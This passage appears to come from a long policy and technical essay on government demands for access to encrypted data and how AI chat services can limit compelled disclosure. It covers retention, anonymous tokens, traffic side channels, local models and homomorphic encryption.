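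3. Access features add complexity, and most security failures come from parts that interact in ways nobody expected. Developers all over the world would have to build these features into very different products. Because police would use them in secret, outsiders would find them hard to test.
4. Somebody has to hold the keys, whether it is the company, an agency or a third party. That store would be worth far more to an attacker than any single user's phone.
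5. Companies sell the same product in many countries. If one government gets access, others will ask for it, and nobody has proposed a workable rule for deciding which of them should have it.

They concluded that the governments bear the burden of proof, and that legislators should reject any demand for access without a concrete technical proposal. The first three steps are about engineering, and clever design might weaken them. The fourth matters most, because it depends on whether any institution can guard such a store against foreign intelligence services for decades.

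In 2024 American officials discovered that Chinese state hackers, whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into several large American phone companies. The FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency said that the hackers had stolen call records, compromised the private communications of a small number of people in government and politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance requests. Press reports said that some of the intrusion took place in the systems that carriers run to comply with wiretap orders.

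Critics of CALEA had warned for years that the wiretap systems would attract spies, and they were right. But the incident proves a little less than they sometimes claim. Public accounts do not establish that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems, and carriers can access the audio of most ordinary calls, so an intruder deep in the network could listen without those systems. The wiretap systems added information about whom the United States was watching. Afterwards, American officials advised people to use end-to-end encrypted apps, which some of the same agencies had criticized for years.

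### The case for lawful access

The British government compares access to encrypted data with a physical search. Its spokesperson told Martin that a judge can authorise police to search a home, a parcel or a car, and that "the online world is no different." On this view, elected governments and independent judges, not technology companies, should decide how far privacy goes. Some crimes, especially child abuse, leave most of their evidence in messages and files. The children in abuse images also have a privacy interest, which is overlooked when the dispute is framed, as it usually is, as one between users and police.

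Supporters of exceptional access can also point out that the risk is a matter of degree. By default, Apple holds the keys to most iCloud data worldwide, and no known disaster has followed. A law requiring Apple to keep doing this would not create a new kind of danger. This argument seems better than opponents usually admit. But it doesn't address the risk to dissidents and journalists, who most need the stronger setting, and the absence of a known theft is weak evidence about what capable spies have done.

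If companies give police no way into encrypted devices, police will hack them instead, as the FBI did in 2016. Hacking at least has to be aimed at particular targets, but it also gives governments a reason to leave flaws unrepaired in widely used phones.

The most careful proposal from the government side came in 2018 from Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. They conceded that investigators should not expect to gain access every time, and that no scheme should give governments unfettered access or change the basic trust between a service and its users. They also thought that the details of any scheme would probably become public, and that criminals would not all switch services as a result.

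Levy and Robinson's example left the encryption intact. In a group chat, the provider runs the directory that each phone uses to look up which devices belong to the conversation. With a warrant, the provider could add a police device to the directory without showing it to the members. Each member's phone would then encrypt every message for the police as well. Levy and Robinson argued that this was no more intrusive than the clips engineers once attached to telephone lines.

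In 2019 forty-seven companies, organisations and experts, including Apple, Google and WhatsApp, replied to Levy and Robinson's proposal in an open letter. They said that the provider would have to insert an extra key into the conversation and change the app so that it no longer warned members about new participants. Every user would receive the changed app, whether or not they were a suspect. Users could no longer rely on the app to show who was in a chat, which seems to breach Levy and Robinson's own principle about trust. A hacker or a dishonest employee with control of the directory could use the same method.

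Levy said the proposal was hypothetical and meant to start a discussion. A silent participant would also be harder to hide now, because in 2023 WhatsApp and Apple both introduced ways for phones to check the user directory against a log of keys. The proposal is still useful to designers because it shows that control of the directory can be worth as much as a decryption key.

### Scanning on the user's own device

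Client-side scanning checks content on the user's device and reports matches. It appeals to governments because it happens before the content is encrypted. Apple announced the most detailed version in August 2021, for photos users were uploading to iCloud.

The iPhone would compute a fingerprint of each photo with a program called NeuralHash, designed to give the same result if someone resized or recoloured the picture. It would compare the fingerprint with a list of known child abuse images from child-safety organisations. The list would be blinded, so that neither the user nor the phone could tell what was on it or whether a photo had matched. The phone would attach an encrypted voucher to the upload. Apple could open the vouchers only once an account had about 30 matches, and a person would then review the pictures. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at one in a trillion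 per year.

Within two weeks of Apple's announcement, researchers had extracted NeuralHash from an iPhone and produced pairs of different pictures with the same fingerprint. Apple paused its scanning plan in September and abandoned it the following year. Apple had planned a second check on its servers, so the collisions alone did not defeat the system. The objection that the list of targeted pictures could grow was harder to answer. Apple promised to refuse any government that wanted other pictures added, but the system would have made it technically able to comply.

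"Bugs in Our Pockets", published in October 2021 by fourteen researchers, many of whom had also written "Keys Under Doormats", developed that objection. It argued that scanning everyone's device for targeted material is bulk interception, even if software does it on millions of phones. No technical barrier limits the scanner to child abuse images, and users cannot inspect the list of targeted material. Criminals with a copy of the scanner can alter their images until it stops detecting them, and pranksters can make innocent images that it flags. Apple largely came to agree, and in 2023 told a child-safety group that scanning for one kind of content opens the way to bulk surveillance.

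Levy and Robinson disagreed in a 2022 paper, saying they saw no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many situations, for instance if several independent child-protection bodies had to agree on each entry in the list. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, says that matching known images already works and preserves privacy. The two sides are partly discussing different tools. A matcher for known images is accurate and limited in scope as long as its list contains only abuse images, whereas a classifier that looks for new images or for grooming (adults approaching children online for sex) has to judge each case and will get some wrong.

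The European Union has argued over scanning encrypted messages since 2022, when the European Commission proposed a regulation on child sexual abuse that opponents call Chat Control. The first draft included client-side scanning of these messages. Rudl (2026) recounts in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that the European Parliament rejected that part and the member states eventually did too. An interim law from July 2026 allows providers to scan messages voluntarily until 3 April 2028, but excludes end-to-end encrypted messages.

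Negotiators are now working on permanent rules. At least nine governments want to let providers search for known images, new images and grooming, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). Parliament wants to allow searches only for known images, and only if they target particular users and are approved in advance. By late November the two sides had provisionally excluded encrypted messages.

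In a draft leaked on 1 December, the Irish government, which chairs the member states' side, proposed dropping the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that the German Bar Association warns this could allow client-side scanning after all. Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to the campaigner Breyer (2026) in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*. The next talks are due on 8 December, and the interim law continues if they fail.

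The rules apply mainly to services people use to message each other, so they probably don't cover an ordinary chatbot, though they might cover an AI feature inside a messaging app.

### What a designer can test

Governments obtain the data that companies store. Apple fought the order to unlock the San Bernardino phone but handed over the backups without a court fight. Whittaker gives a grimmer example, a mother in Nebraska who went to prison after helping her daughter end a pregnancy. The evidence included unencrypted Facebook Messenger chats that Meta had given to the police. A designer can take the items requested in the subpoena to Signal, add prompts, uploaded files, saved "memories" and safety scores, and write down what the service would produce for each. Any data the service would produce will probably reach an investigator at some point.

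Inability holds best when it is older than the order. In none of these disputes did a court punish a company for failing to produce text that it had never been able to read, and a single clear counterexample would badly damage the lesson. Levison's penalty was for withholding a key that he had. The practical test is to look for any one secret in the company's hands that opens many users' data, such as Lavabit's TLS key, or that can make users' devices accept altered software, such as Apple's signing key. If there is one, somebody will eventually ask for it or ask the company to use it. (Defences against an order to ship altered software are a subject of their own.)

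When a company truly cannot provide access, governments tend to look for another way to get it. They may pass a law requiring companies to build the capability, as Britain did. India requires large messaging services to be able to identify the first sender of a message, which they could do without revealing any content. Governments may also hack the device or covertly weaken the product. Whittaker describes BULLRUN, an NSA programme that began in 2000, soon after the United States relaxed its controls on encryption. Under the programme, the agency allegedly paid the security company RSA $10 million to put a vulnerability into its software.

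A government may also press for a protected product to be withdrawn, as happened with Advanced Data Protection in Britain. In 2024 Nevada's attorney general asked a court to stop Meta from offering end-to-end encrypted messaging to minors, but the court refused to issue an emergency order. A designer can prepare for withdrawal by checking what would happen to existing users if the company had to turn off the protection in one country tomorrow. The design is adequate if those users' old conversations stay protected and they learn of the change before anything new becomes readable.

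### Where the comparison with AI breaks

Green points out that servers never needed to process the contents of encrypted messages and backups, whereas a language model has to compute on the text. An AI provider can therefore encrypt saved conversations so that, like Signal, it has no readable text to hand over. But when it handles live prompts on an ordinary server, it is closer to Lavabit, because it continually receives readable text.

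Once the provider stores nothing, the dispute moves from disclosure to capture and modification, where these precedents help less.

Secret changes are also easier to make to an AI service that runs on the provider's servers. The FBI needed Apple's signature in 2016 because the lock was on a phone, and outsiders would have noticed a British version of iCloud, partly because experts can examine the software on their own devices. Outsiders cannot examine an ordinary server this way to find logging code that an AI provider has added.

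Many AI providers also scan prompts for their own purposes, using classifiers to detect misuse. A company that already scans every prompt cannot credibly tell a judge that scanning is impossible.

Running the model on the phone avoids the server but revives the dispute over client-side scanning in a more serious form. In 2021, Apple had to build a special program to recognise a fixed list of pictures. An assistant that reads its owner's messages to summarise them can already recognise almost anything a government could describe in a sentence, and it would mainly need an instruction to report what it finds.

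## Keeping fewer records

A provider cannot disclose a record it does not have, so keeping fewer records is the simplest defence against compelled disclosure. It is hard to do in practice because an AI service keeps many records besides the chats that users see, usually for a sensible reason, and dropping any of them disadvantages someone.

| Record | Why providers keep it | What suffers without it | How to shrink it |
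|---|---|---|---|
| Logged prompts and outputs | To investigate abuse and faults | Staff cannot look back at a reported chat | Delete within days, or log only flagged requests |
| Chat history | So users can reopen old chats | Chats vanish when the user leaves | Keep it on the device or under the user's key |
| Long-term memory | To personalise answers | Users have to repeat themselves | As for chat history |
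| Prompt cache | To avoid recomputing long prompts | Answers get slower and dearer | Hold it in working memory for minutes |
| Classifier scores | To spot repeated misuse | Every offence looks like the first | Keep a short-lived count per account |
| Billing records | To charge customers and satisfy tax law | The company cannot charge by use | Store daily totals, or sell anonymous tokens |
| Network addresses | To block floods and bots | Attackers are harder to shut out | Delete within hours, or put a relay in front |
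| Crash dumps | To diagnose failures | Faults take longer to fix | Strip out user data, or switch dumps off |
| Backups | To recover from disasters | A failed disk destroys data | Leave chats out, or encrypt them and delete the keys |

Some of these records reveal more than their names suggest. Long-term memory consists of notes about the user that the service carries from one chat to the next. A page of these notes may be more useful to an investigator than a year of chats, because the model has already picked out the important facts. A self-harm classifier score linked to an account and a time is sensitive even without the text of the conversation. Even a bill that lists each request shows when someone was talking to the model and for how long.

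A prompt cache holds the intermediate numbers that the model computed from a prompt. Someone with the model can probably reconstruct the prompt from them, so a designer should treat the cache as readable.

A crash dump is a copy of a program's memory at the moment it failed, including any prompts it was handling. Apple forbids its protected servers from keeping user data after the reply "via logging or for debugging", which makes its engineers' work harder. Deleting a chat from backups is awkward because nobody wants to edit them. The usual solution is to encrypt each chat under its own key, store the keys elsewhere, and delete the key when the chat expires, which makes every backup copy unreadable at once.

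There are serious reasons to keep logs. If a company keeps 30 days of text, its staff can investigate a threat reported a week late, and a customer whose account it wrongly suspended can show what they wrote.

### What zero data retention covers

Zero data retention still leaves some records. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company does not store prompts or responses "at rest after the API response is returned". This policy covers only the text itself, which can still be held in memory during processing. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers. OpenAI treats billing, usage statistics and account details as "system data", separate from customer content.

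Both companies offer the arrangement to approved business customers of the API. Anthropic's standard version doesn't cover its free and paid consumer plans, the ordinary chat interfaces it sells to businesses, its web console for developers, or features that need storage to work. Anthropic keeps batches of queued requests for 29 days, data from the containers in which the model runs code for up to 30 days, and uploaded files until they expire or the customer deletes them. OpenAI may also store conversations, files and batch jobs for zero-retention customers who use features that depend on them.

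A customer can step outside the arrangement without noticing. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block a feature that zero retention does not cover. One engineer at a law firm who switches on file uploads could therefore put client documents back within reach of an order. (Anthropic's most capable models require 30 days' retention for safety monitoring, which OpenAI hopes to avoid with a system called Private Safety Processing.)

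Both companies also make exceptions for suspicious content. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat, the company may keep the text for up to two years. OpenAI scans the images and files that customers submit, and a person may review images that its classifier flags as suspected child sexual abuse. As OpenAI points out, American law requires it to report such material when it is apparent, but the law does not require providers to search for it.

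The child-abuse exception is easy to defend and probably affects very few customers. But it means the system can already move live requests into lasting storage when a classifier flags them. An authority that wanted more records could ask for a change to the classifier, which is much less work than building a new logging system.

Zero retention limits only what the provider keeps. A therapy app built on a zero-retention API may store every conversation on its own servers, where the government can obtain it with a warrant. Employers often want an archive too. Anthropic's compliance service for businesses stores transcripts of sessions in some of its apps for six years by default.

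An auditor can test what a deployment keeps by using a made-up phrase that appears nowhere else. The auditor sends the phrase through every feature the customer uses, crashes a test server while it is processing the phrase, and searches the logs, caches, crash dumps and backups a day later. Repeating the search after the longest advertised deletion period shows whether deletion works.

### History under the user's key

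Most people want to keep their old chats, so a consumer service can't just delete them. The simplest alternative is to store them only on the user's device. The provider then has no copy, but a user who loses their phone loses the history too, and chats from the phone don't appear on their laptop.

A provider can store and synchronise chat history without being able to read it. The user's device can generate a random key, encrypt each chat with it, and upload the ciphertext. A second device gets the key from the first, for instance by scanning a code on its screen. Searches of old chats have to run on the device, and a user who loses every device and the recovery code loses the history for good. A provider that keeps a spare key can restore the history, but it can also decrypt the chats for a court. The same is true if the provider's own server manages the key, as Anthropic's does for one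 feature that briefly holds conversations in memory.

Long-term memory can work the same way. With Anthropic's memory tool for developers, the model sends requests to read or write notes, and the customer's own software stores them. An app could keep those notes on the phone and send only the ones needed to answer a question.

User-held keys protect a chat only while it is in storage. When the user reopens an old conversation and asks another question, the device decrypts the earlier messages and sends them to the model as context. On an ordinary server, the provider can then read the whole conversation again. Even while the chats are encrypted in storage, the provider can see the number, size and dates of the files.

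### Separating the person from the prompt

A provider that has to read prompts can still avoid knowing who wrote them. It needs a way to recognize paying customers without a login and a way to hide their network addresses.

Blind signatures solve the login problem. David Chaum, who invented them in the early 1980s, compared them to signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The signature goes through to the slip inside, and the signer never sees the slip. A chatbot could use them like this:

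1. The user's app logs in normally, and the provider checks that the subscription is paid.
2. The app invents a long random number, the token, and computes a fingerprint of it, *m*. It then picks another random number, *r*, and sends the provider *m* × *r*^*e*, where *e* is part of the provider's public key. Multiplying by *r*^*e* hides *m*. (All the arithmetic is modulo a large number that is also in the public key.)
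3. The provider signs what it received by raising it to its secret power *d*. The keys are built so that this gives *m*^*d* × *r*.
4. The app divides by *r*. It now has *m*^*d*, a valid signature on a token that the provider has never seen.
5. Later the app sends the token and signature with a prompt, in place of a login. The provider checks the signature, and checks that nobody has spent the token before.

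The provider learns that a subscriber sent the prompt but cannot tell which one. For any token and any blinded value, some blinding factor *r* would connect them, so the provider's records are equally consistent with any subscriber being the sender.

Privacy Pass is a set of internet standards built on this idea. *The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024) lists proof of subscription to a private service as one use. One of its goals is that a service cannot link a token to the moment it was issued, even with the issuer's help, so the same provider can safely issue and accept tokens. The paper also describes ways this protection can fail. A dishonest provider could sign each user's tokens with a different key, so apps need to check that everyone gets the same one. Apps should also fetch tokens well before they need them, since a token issued at 10:04 and spent at 10:05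 is easy to trace.

Apple uses a two-stage token system for its protected servers. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a device first shows its authorisation to an identity service to get a "token-granting token", then redeems that for one-time tokens.

Tokens don't hide the network address, which often leads back to a household. Dropping addresses altogether is difficult, because services use them to keep out bots. Privacy Guides (2025) notes that sites sometimes block users of VPNs and Tor, two tools for hiding an address, for this reason. Oblivious HTTP instead splits the knowledge between two companies. Thomson and Wood, in *Oblivious HTTP*, set out the steps:

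1. The app obtains the public key of the provider's gateway, the machine that will receive its requests.
2. It encrypts the prompt and token with that key and sends the result to a relay.
3. The relay forwards the ciphertext to the gateway without the user's address.
4. The gateway decrypts the request, gets an answer from the model, and encrypts it so that only that app can read it.
5. The relay passes the answer back.

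The relay can identify the user but cannot read the question, which it forwards in encrypted form to the provider. The provider can read the question but sees only the relay's address. This works only if the relay and the provider are run by different organisations that do not share records. If they do share them, they can match each question to its user exactly, because the same ciphertext leaves the relay and reaches the provider's gateway.

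The assumption has to hold against court orders as well as bribery. An authority with power over both companies could order the relay to record addresses and the provider to record prompts, then match the two sets of records itself. Using a relay in another country makes this harder, provided the company that runs it is not subject to the same courts. Thomson and Wood warn that anyone with both the gateway's key and the relay's cooperation could decrypt every request made under that key. The provider should therefore change the key often and destroy the old ones.

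Here too, a dishonest gateway could give one user a unique key and use it to recognise them. The security firm Trail of Bits found such a weakness when it audited Meta's protected mode for WhatsApp.

Oblivious HTTP is less suited to chat than to tasks such as looking up a web address. It stops the provider from linking requests by their connection, but a chatbot app resends the earlier messages with each new one, so the provider can see that they belong to the same conversation. A login cookie, a page of saved memories or a pasted CV would identify the user. Anonymity also makes misuse harder to stop, because a provider that doesn't know who wrote a dangerous prompt can refuse to answer it but cannot close the user's account.

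### What encrypted traffic gives away

Encryption hides the words of an answer but not their length. Most TLS connections use ciphers that make the ciphertext as long as the plaintext plus a constant. Most chatbots stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it, so anyone watching the connection can see the size and timing of each piece. An agency could order an internet carrier to copy this traffic, and the AI provider might never hear about it.

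In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) measured how much the sizes and timing of encrypted replies reveal. The two Microsoft researchers had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal. They sent each version 100 times to 28 hosted models, mixed in with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and recorded only the replies' sizes and timing. They then trained classifiers on 80 of the versions and tested them on the other 20.

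Each classifier's score combines precision (the share of flagged chats that were about money laundering) with recall (the share of money-laundering chats that the classifier caught). A perfect classifier scores 100 per cent. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97 per cent. For the most resistant model, one of Amazon's, it scored 71 per cent.

McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how well a watcher would do if only one chat in 10,000 were about the topic. For 17 models, they projected that the watcher could catch a fifth of those chats with no false alarms. That projection is fragile because the classifier was tested on at most 11,716 unrelated questions. By my arithmetic, a single false alarm among them would have cut the projected precision from 100 per cent to about 19 per cent.

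OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined to. OpenAI and Microsoft add a random amount of padding to each piece of a streamed answer. For one model on Microsoft's cloud, this lowered the attack's score from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent, and Microsoft considers what remains "no longer a practical risk". That may be right for mass surveillance, even though the drop is small. In the main experiment, the attack scored about 93 per cent against one model, yet for a watcher trying to catch a tenth of the target chats, only 2 per cent of the chats flagged were projected to be real targets. An agency following a single suspect has far fewer innocent chats to sift, so the padding protects that person less.

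Other attacks try to recover the text. In 2024 Weiss and colleagues reconstructed answers from the lengths of their tokens. *SkillWatermark* (2026) reports that padding and grouping tokens have since made that method ineffective, although recovery still works in specialised fields such as medicine and law.

*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides the evidence for those fields. The attacker first uses the victim's medical or legal app as an ordinary customer and builds a library of conversations and their traffic patterns. The attacker then finds the examples most similar to the victim's traffic and has a language model write conversations that would fit it, improving the guess over several rounds. On average this recovered about 70 per cent of the information in each conversation. Zhang and colleagues found full defences in only one of the seven common set-ups they examined. The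 attack relies on a narrow subject and a known app, and would probably recover much less from a general chatbot.

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) correctly guessed which of six categories a prompt belonged to, such as coding or summarising, 76.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent by chance. They used only 60 different prompts and ran open models on their own server, so the result is only weak evidence about services that pad their traffic.

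A provider can prevent most of the leak by sending pieces of a fixed size at a fixed rate, which uses more bandwidth and adds delay, or by sending the whole answer at once when it is finished. The second option still reveals the answer's total length unless the provider pads it. The leak also affects Oblivious HTTP, because a relay's operator can see the user's address and where each message begins and ends, and so could guess at topics without the provider's help.

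### Three billion chats

A service with 10 million users who each have 10 chats a day handles 100 million chats a day. If the provider keeps each chat for 30 days, it holds 3 billion at any time, including 300 from each user, and could be forced to disclose them. A court can also order the provider to stop deleting chats, as happened to OpenAI in the New York Times case, and the total then grows by 100 million a day.

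If the provider keeps text only in working memory, for a minute per chat, its machines hold about 70,000 chats at any moment, and each is gone before anyone could serve an order. But if the provider makes an exception for chats flagged by a classifier, and the classifier flags one in a thousand, keeping those for two years will leave it with 73 million chats, all selected because they looked suspicious.

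| Design | Readable chats when an order arrives | Chats it could record per day afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day logs | 3 billion | 100 million |
| 24-hour logs | 100 million | 100 million |
| One minute in memory | About 70,000, briefly | 100 million |
| One minute in memory, flagged chats kept for two years | 73 million | 100 million |
| History under users' keys, ordinary servers | Only those in use | 100 million |

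The last column is the same in every row because compelled capture remains feasible throughout. The model always runs on an ordinary server, where the provider can read the prompt and add logging code unnoticed. Storage would not prevent capture either, since at 10 kilobytes a chat, a day's conversations come to one terabyte, which fits on a single ordinary drive.

With near-zero retention, an authority can't get last month's chats, and in the United States it would generally need a wiretap order to collect future ones. If the service also uses anonymous tokens and a relay, a provider ordered to record one named customer could not tell which requests were theirs. The provider could still record everyone's requests and search the text for the customer's name.

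## Keeping readable text off the provider's servers

If readable prompts reach a provider's servers, an authority can order the provider to record them, even if it normally keeps little. To prevent this, the text has to either stay on the user's own machine and be processed by a local model, or be sent as ciphertext that the provider's servers can compute on without decrypting. Local models already work well for many tasks, but computing on ciphertext is still too slow for an ordinary chat.

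### The arithmetic of local models

A language model consists mostly of numbers called parameters, or weights, and the machine has to hold all of them in memory:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits each. Users can round them to 4 bits, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. A model with 8 billion parameters then needs about 4 GB of memory, plus some for the conversation.

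To write each token, the processor has to read the weights from memory, and for a single user this usually takes longer than the calculations. That gives a rough ceiling on speed:

tokens per second ≈ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

At 100 GB a second, the 4 GB model can generate about 25 tokens a second. The table applies both formulas to three machines. The phone and laptop figures are typical of recent expensive devices. The workstation has one RTX PRO 6000 graphics card, with the specifications listed in *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

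| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Most tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 12 GB | 75 GB/s | 8 billion | 4 GB | 19 |
| Laptop | 32 GB | 150 GB/s | 31 billion | 15.5 GB | 10 |
| Workstation | 96 GB | 1,600 GB/s | 70 billion | 35 GB | 46 |

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) uses human reading speed, about one word every 200 milliseconds, as its standard for acceptable speed. That is about seven tokens a second in English, so all three machines could keep up with a reader. Real speeds are lower than these ceilings, though. The laptop's owner would also wait more than three minutes for an answer if the model first wrote 2,000 tokens of private reasoning.

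Mixture-of-experts models are faster because they use only some of their weights for each token. Inkling-2-Mini, from the company Thinking Machines, has 26 billion parameters but uses about 5 billion for each token. At 4 bits it takes up 13 GB, but the laptop reads only 2.5 GB per token, which raises its ceiling to 60 tokens a second. The whole model must still fit in memory, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters would need 1.2 terabytes at 4 bits, or thirteen of the workstation's cards.

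### What the user gives up

SvelteBench, a coding test for the web framework Svelte, ranks locally run models alongside hosted ones. Inkling-2-Mini scored 97.8 per cent on its developer's cloud service and 94.4 per cent as a 4-bit copy on the tester's laptop, where each answer took about two minutes. Google's Gemma 4 31B, which would fit on the same laptop at 4 bits, scored 100 per cent through Google's service. Another 38 models also scored 100 per cent.

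These results show that a laptop-sized model can do useful work, but they say little about the gap at the top. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.9 per cent, below Gemma, and a test that ranks those two in that order is too easy to separate them. On harder problems the gap is much wider, at least for models that fit on a phone. Belfort's *Current limitations*, by a startup that sells encrypted computing, concedes that the model it uses, Llama 3.1 8B, "falls far short of today's frontier models in reasoning and knowledge". (That model dates from 2024, and newer ones of the same size are better.)

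Users also need the weights, and *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) points out that a provider may not release them. A company whose business depends on keeping its best model secret will not put it on a customer's laptop, even if the laptop could run it.

### Demands that survive a local model

When a model runs on the user's machine, the provider has no chats to disclose or prompts to capture. An auditor can check this fairly easily by disconnecting the machine from the internet to see whether the assistant still works, then reconnecting it and recording everything the machine sends.

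Police can still seize the device, and if the app saves its history, an unlocked phone may give them years of conversations. The app should encrypt its history with a key that depends on the passcode, and let users turn saving off. It should also keep the history out of ordinary cloud backups, which would put the text on a server, possibly under a key that the backup company holds, as happened with the San Bernardino attacker's iCloud data.

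An authority can also order the maker of the app or the operating system to send out copies of what the user types, so a local model still needs protection against compelled updates. A user can avoid this problem by downloading the weights once and running them on a computer that never goes online, but few people will want to work that way.

Web searches are a more ordinary leak. A local model has no information about events after its training, so the app often lets it search the web. If someone asks whether a new drug is safe with their kidney disease, the search engine may receive the drug's name, the disease and the user's network address, and an investigator can then ask the search company for its records. Tools that book flights or look up maps create the same risk. An app can show each outgoing query and ask the user to approve it, although people soon stop reading such requests.

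*Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a June 2026 interview in which Whittaker, Signal's president, argued that AI agents needing access to messages, calendars and credit cards amount to pervasive surveillance infrastructure. She also called Microsoft's Copilot agents a backdoor. An assistant that can read the screen can read Signal messages after the phone has decrypted them. If it also keeps a searchable index of what it has read, anyone who seizes the phone can use that index to learn about the owner's life.

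Whittaker's objection is strong, but it concerns what an assistant can access, so it mostly doesn't apply to a local chatbot that receives only what the user types. A designer can limit an assistant's access by making it ask permission separately for each app, letting messaging apps refuse, and not building a permanent index. These limits make the assistant less useful, since much of its appeal is that users don't have to tell it things like when their dentist's appointment is. Without them, running the model locally leaves the same opening for surveillance as client-side scanning.

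Local models don't prevent compelled service either, because an agency can download openly published weights like anyone else. They also remove the provider's chance to notice someone planning an attack and close the account. This loss of safety grows as the models that fit on a laptop improve.

### Redacting and routing on the device

Some designs keep the hosted model but have a small local one inspect the text first. AINews' *OpenAI Privacy Filter Redacts Personal Data Before AI Processing* describes one such model, OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which has 1.5 billion parameters, uses 50 million at a time, and can run on a laptop or in a web browser. It reads up to 128,000 tokens in one pass and labels those in eight categories: people's names, addresses, emails, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Software then replaces each labelled passage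 with a marker such as "PRIVATE_PERSON". An app could keep a list of the replacements on the device and put the real names back into the answer.

On a standard test, the filter caught 98 per cent of the private details, and 94 per cent of what it flagged was private. At that rate, if misses are independent, a legal file with 50 private details has a 64 per cent chance of at least one getting through. The filter does worse on uncommon names, initials, specialised identifiers and text in languages other than English. Training it on a little data from one field raised its combined score there from 54 to 96 per cent, so a hospital or law firm should probably do that before relying on it. OpenAI says the filter is not an anonymisation tool.

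Redaction has a more basic limit against surveillance demands. It removes names, but the rest of the text can still identify someone, as OpenAI pointed out when it objected to handing over 20 million chats. If the user is logged in, the provider already knows who they are. Redaction is more useful for protecting third parties, such as the patients in a doctor's notes, because an investigator searching a provider's logs for a patient's name would usually find nothing.

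With routing, a local model answers the prompts it can and sends the rest to the cloud. The prompts it sends are likely to include the long and complicated questions where people reveal most. An authority could also get more text by having the developer lower the threshold for sending prompts on. The prototype in Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) sends the harder work to an enclave, which is meant to prevent the cloud operator from reading that text too. With a 32-billion-parameter model and inputs of about 8,000 tokens, this protection added less than 1 per cent to the delay.

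A designer who splits the model, running the first few layers on the phone and sending the resulting numbers to the server, should treat those numbers as readable text. They look meaningless, but they are not encrypted, and *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reports that attackers have reconstructed users' inputs from them.

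### How a server can compute on ciphertext

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply numbers it cannot read. In a toy version, far too weak for real use, the user picks a secret number, say 101. To encrypt a 1, the user adds a small even number as noise and then a multiple of 101. One encryption of 1 is 707 + 6 + 1 = 714, and another is 404 + 4 + 1 = 409. To decrypt, the user divides by 101 and checks whether the remainder is odd (a 1) or even (a 0).

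A server that doesn't know the secret can multiply 714 by 409 to get 292,026. The user divides that by 101 and gets a remainder of 35, which is odd, so it decrypts to 1, the correct answer for 1 × 1. But the noise has grown, from remainders of 7 and 5 to one of 35. If the server multiplies by 409 again, the remainder should be 35 × 5 = 175, but that is more than 101, so it wraps round to 74. Because 74 is even, the user decrypts a 0 instead of the correct 1.

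Real schemes have the same problem. Most systems for language models use a scheme called CKKS, which encrypts long lists of decimal numbers and lets the server add them, multiply them and shift their positions. Each ciphertext can go through only a limited number of multiplications before the server has to refresh it with a slow procedure called bootstrapping.

In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how the user's device and the server divide the work:

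1. The device splits the prompt into tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers, and encrypts the lists with a key that stays on the device.
2. It sends the server the ciphertext and a set of evaluation keys. These let the server compute on the ciphertext but not decrypt it.
3. The server, which has the model's weights in readable form, runs every layer of the model on the ciphertext.
4. The server returns an encrypted result, and the device decrypts it.

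To write a whole answer, the system has to repeat most of this for every token.

### Why non-linear layers are costly

Much of a language model's work is multiplying lists of numbers by weights and adding up the results, which suits homomorphic encryption. Between these steps come non-linear functions, which addition and multiplication can only approximate. Softmax, for example, turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to one:

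softmax(*x*ᵢ) = *e*^*x*ᵢ ÷ (sum of *e*^*x*ⱼ over all the scores)

The server can't calculate a power of *e* or divide directly. Lim and colleagues give a common workaround for the power, which is to approximate *e*^*x* as (1 + *x*/128)^128, calculated by squaring seven times. For *x* = 1 this gives 2.708, whereas *e* is 2.718. To divide by *a*, the server starts with a guess *g* at 1/*a* and repeatedly replaces it with *g* × (2 − *a* × *g*). With *a* = 4 and a first guess of 0.2, it gets 0.24, then 0.2496, then almost exactly 0.25. Each squaring and each new guess uses up some of the multiplications the ciphertext allows, so the server has to bootstrap more often.

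For this reason, researchers often call the non-linear layers the main bottleneck, which seems right for small models but not always for larger ones. In the timing breakdown in *MOAI* (2026) for Llama 3 8B with a single input token, each layer takes about 24 seconds, including about 18 for multiplying by the large weight matrices and a little over three for bootstrapping. Fan and colleagues also found that an older method spent much of its time converting weights into a form the ciphertexts could use. They reorganised the data to avoid most of that work and made the whole calculation 4.5 times faster.

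### How fast encrypted models run

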